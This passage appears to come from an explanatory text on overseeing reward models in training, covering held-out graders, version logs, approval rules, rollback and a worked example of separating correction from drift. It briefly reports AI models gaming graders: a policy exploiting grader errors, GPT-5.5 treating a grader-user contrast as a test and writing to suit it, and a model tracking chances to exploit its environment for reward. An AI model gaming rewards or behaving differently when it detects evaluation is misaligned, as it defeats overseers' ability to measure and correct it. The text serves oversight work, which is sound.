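Overseers could measure the grader gap before and after an update. If broken promises become rarer but the policy still follows the grader whenever it rewards something other than what the developers want, the update has probably changed mainly the policy's beliefs about the grader.

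### Held-out graders and fixed test sets

A held-out grader is an evaluator that developers never use to train the policy or the reward model. Its criteria stay fixed, so overseers can compare its scores over time even when updates to the reward model make the training rewards incomparable. If the training reward rises while the held-out score falls, overseers have a reason to pause the run.

This protection weakens if developers use the held-out grader to make decisions. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints is best-of-n sampling with n = 20, and repeating such choices favours policies that exploit the grader's errors. The held-out grader may also share the reward model's errors, especially if both learned from the same preferences. And a reward-seeking policy may try to score well with any grader it recognises. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a contrast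 between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote code in the users' style.

Overseers can also have every version of the reward model score the same set of responses, which shows when an update brings back an old error. But the policy's responses become less like the ones in this set as training continues, so it is better to keep the old examples and add a new batch from the current policy at each update.

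A grader can also stay accurate while the way it reaches its verdicts changes. *RightDiff* (2026) trained a grader to explain its choice between two responses by listing their differences. A version rewarded only for its final choice earned about as much reward for its choices as one also trained on the reasons, but its reasons steadily got worse over 200 steps. It was guessing from superficial features, which could easily fail on unfamiliar responses.

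### Logs, approval and rollback

A version log records each reward model's weights, training data, rubric and place in the reward mix, along with when and why developers introduced it. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 saved versions take 14 terabytes, which is manageable for a large developer. The log shows which version was active when a behaviour appeared, but not whether that version caused it.

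Outsiders depend on what developers publish, often in the system card that accompanies a new model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings about graders from two of Anthropic's cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the Fable 5 card, the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this could affect its behaviour. To connect such findings to changes in the reward, outsiders would also need to know what changed and the rate before and after each change.

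A person can realistically approve each new version when developers retrain every few weeks, but not during continuous co-training, since each of PRIME's steps took only about 11 minutes. People can instead approve the rules for automatic updates, such as tests that each version has to pass. EvoRS applied tests like these to proposed rewards. The rules can also limit how far each version differs from the last one a person approved, which keeps small changes from adding up to a large one. If the rules only limited each update to reversing 1% of the rankings on a test set, 50 updates could reverse half of them.

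Developers can also introduce a new reward gradually. They can make two copies of the policy, briefly train one with the old reward and the other with the new one, and ask people to compare the results before continuing with the new reward. This comparison catches only faults that appear quickly. Releasing the resulting policy to a small share of users first limits the harm from faults that appear later.

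Rolling back a reward model doesn't remove what the policy learned from it. If an update at step 3,000 introduces a fault and overseers notice at step 5,000, they have to restore the policy from step 3,000 as well, which discards 2,000 steps of training. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it still had the previous version. If later updates corrected other faults, developers also have to decide which of those corrections to keep.

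### Telling correction from drift

Suppose overseers compare the old and new reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses, including recent ones from the current policy, and the two models rank 120 of the pairs differently. That 12% disagreement rate doesn't show whether the update improved the reward model.

The overseers therefore ask people to judge the 120 disputed pairs, without showing them which version preferred which response. The labellers should be different people from those who supplied the data for the update, since that group's choices would tend to favour the new version. Imagine these results:

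| Type of prompt | Disputed pairs | People agree with the new version | People agree with the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Personal advice | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 120 | 84 | 36 |

Overall, the update is a correction. People side with the new version on 70% of the disputed pairs, and its accuracy on the full set is (84 − 36)/1,000, or 4.8 percentage points, higher. But they side with it on only 9 of the 30 disputed pairs about personal advice. If the two versions were equally good on advice, a result this low would occur only about 2% of the time. The update has probably corrected the reward for factual questions and caused drift in the reward for advice. The overseers could keep the old version for advice prompts while they collect more labels on them.

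If hurried labellers miss the same errors as the new version of the reward model, drift will look like correction. Giving labellers more time, reliable sources or expert help makes this less likely.

Labelling only the disputed pairs also misses errors that both versions make. Suppose the overseers label a random 100 of the 880 undisputed pairs and find that people disagree with both versions on 22 of them. That implies about 194 such pairs among the 880, which is more than the number of disputed pairs.
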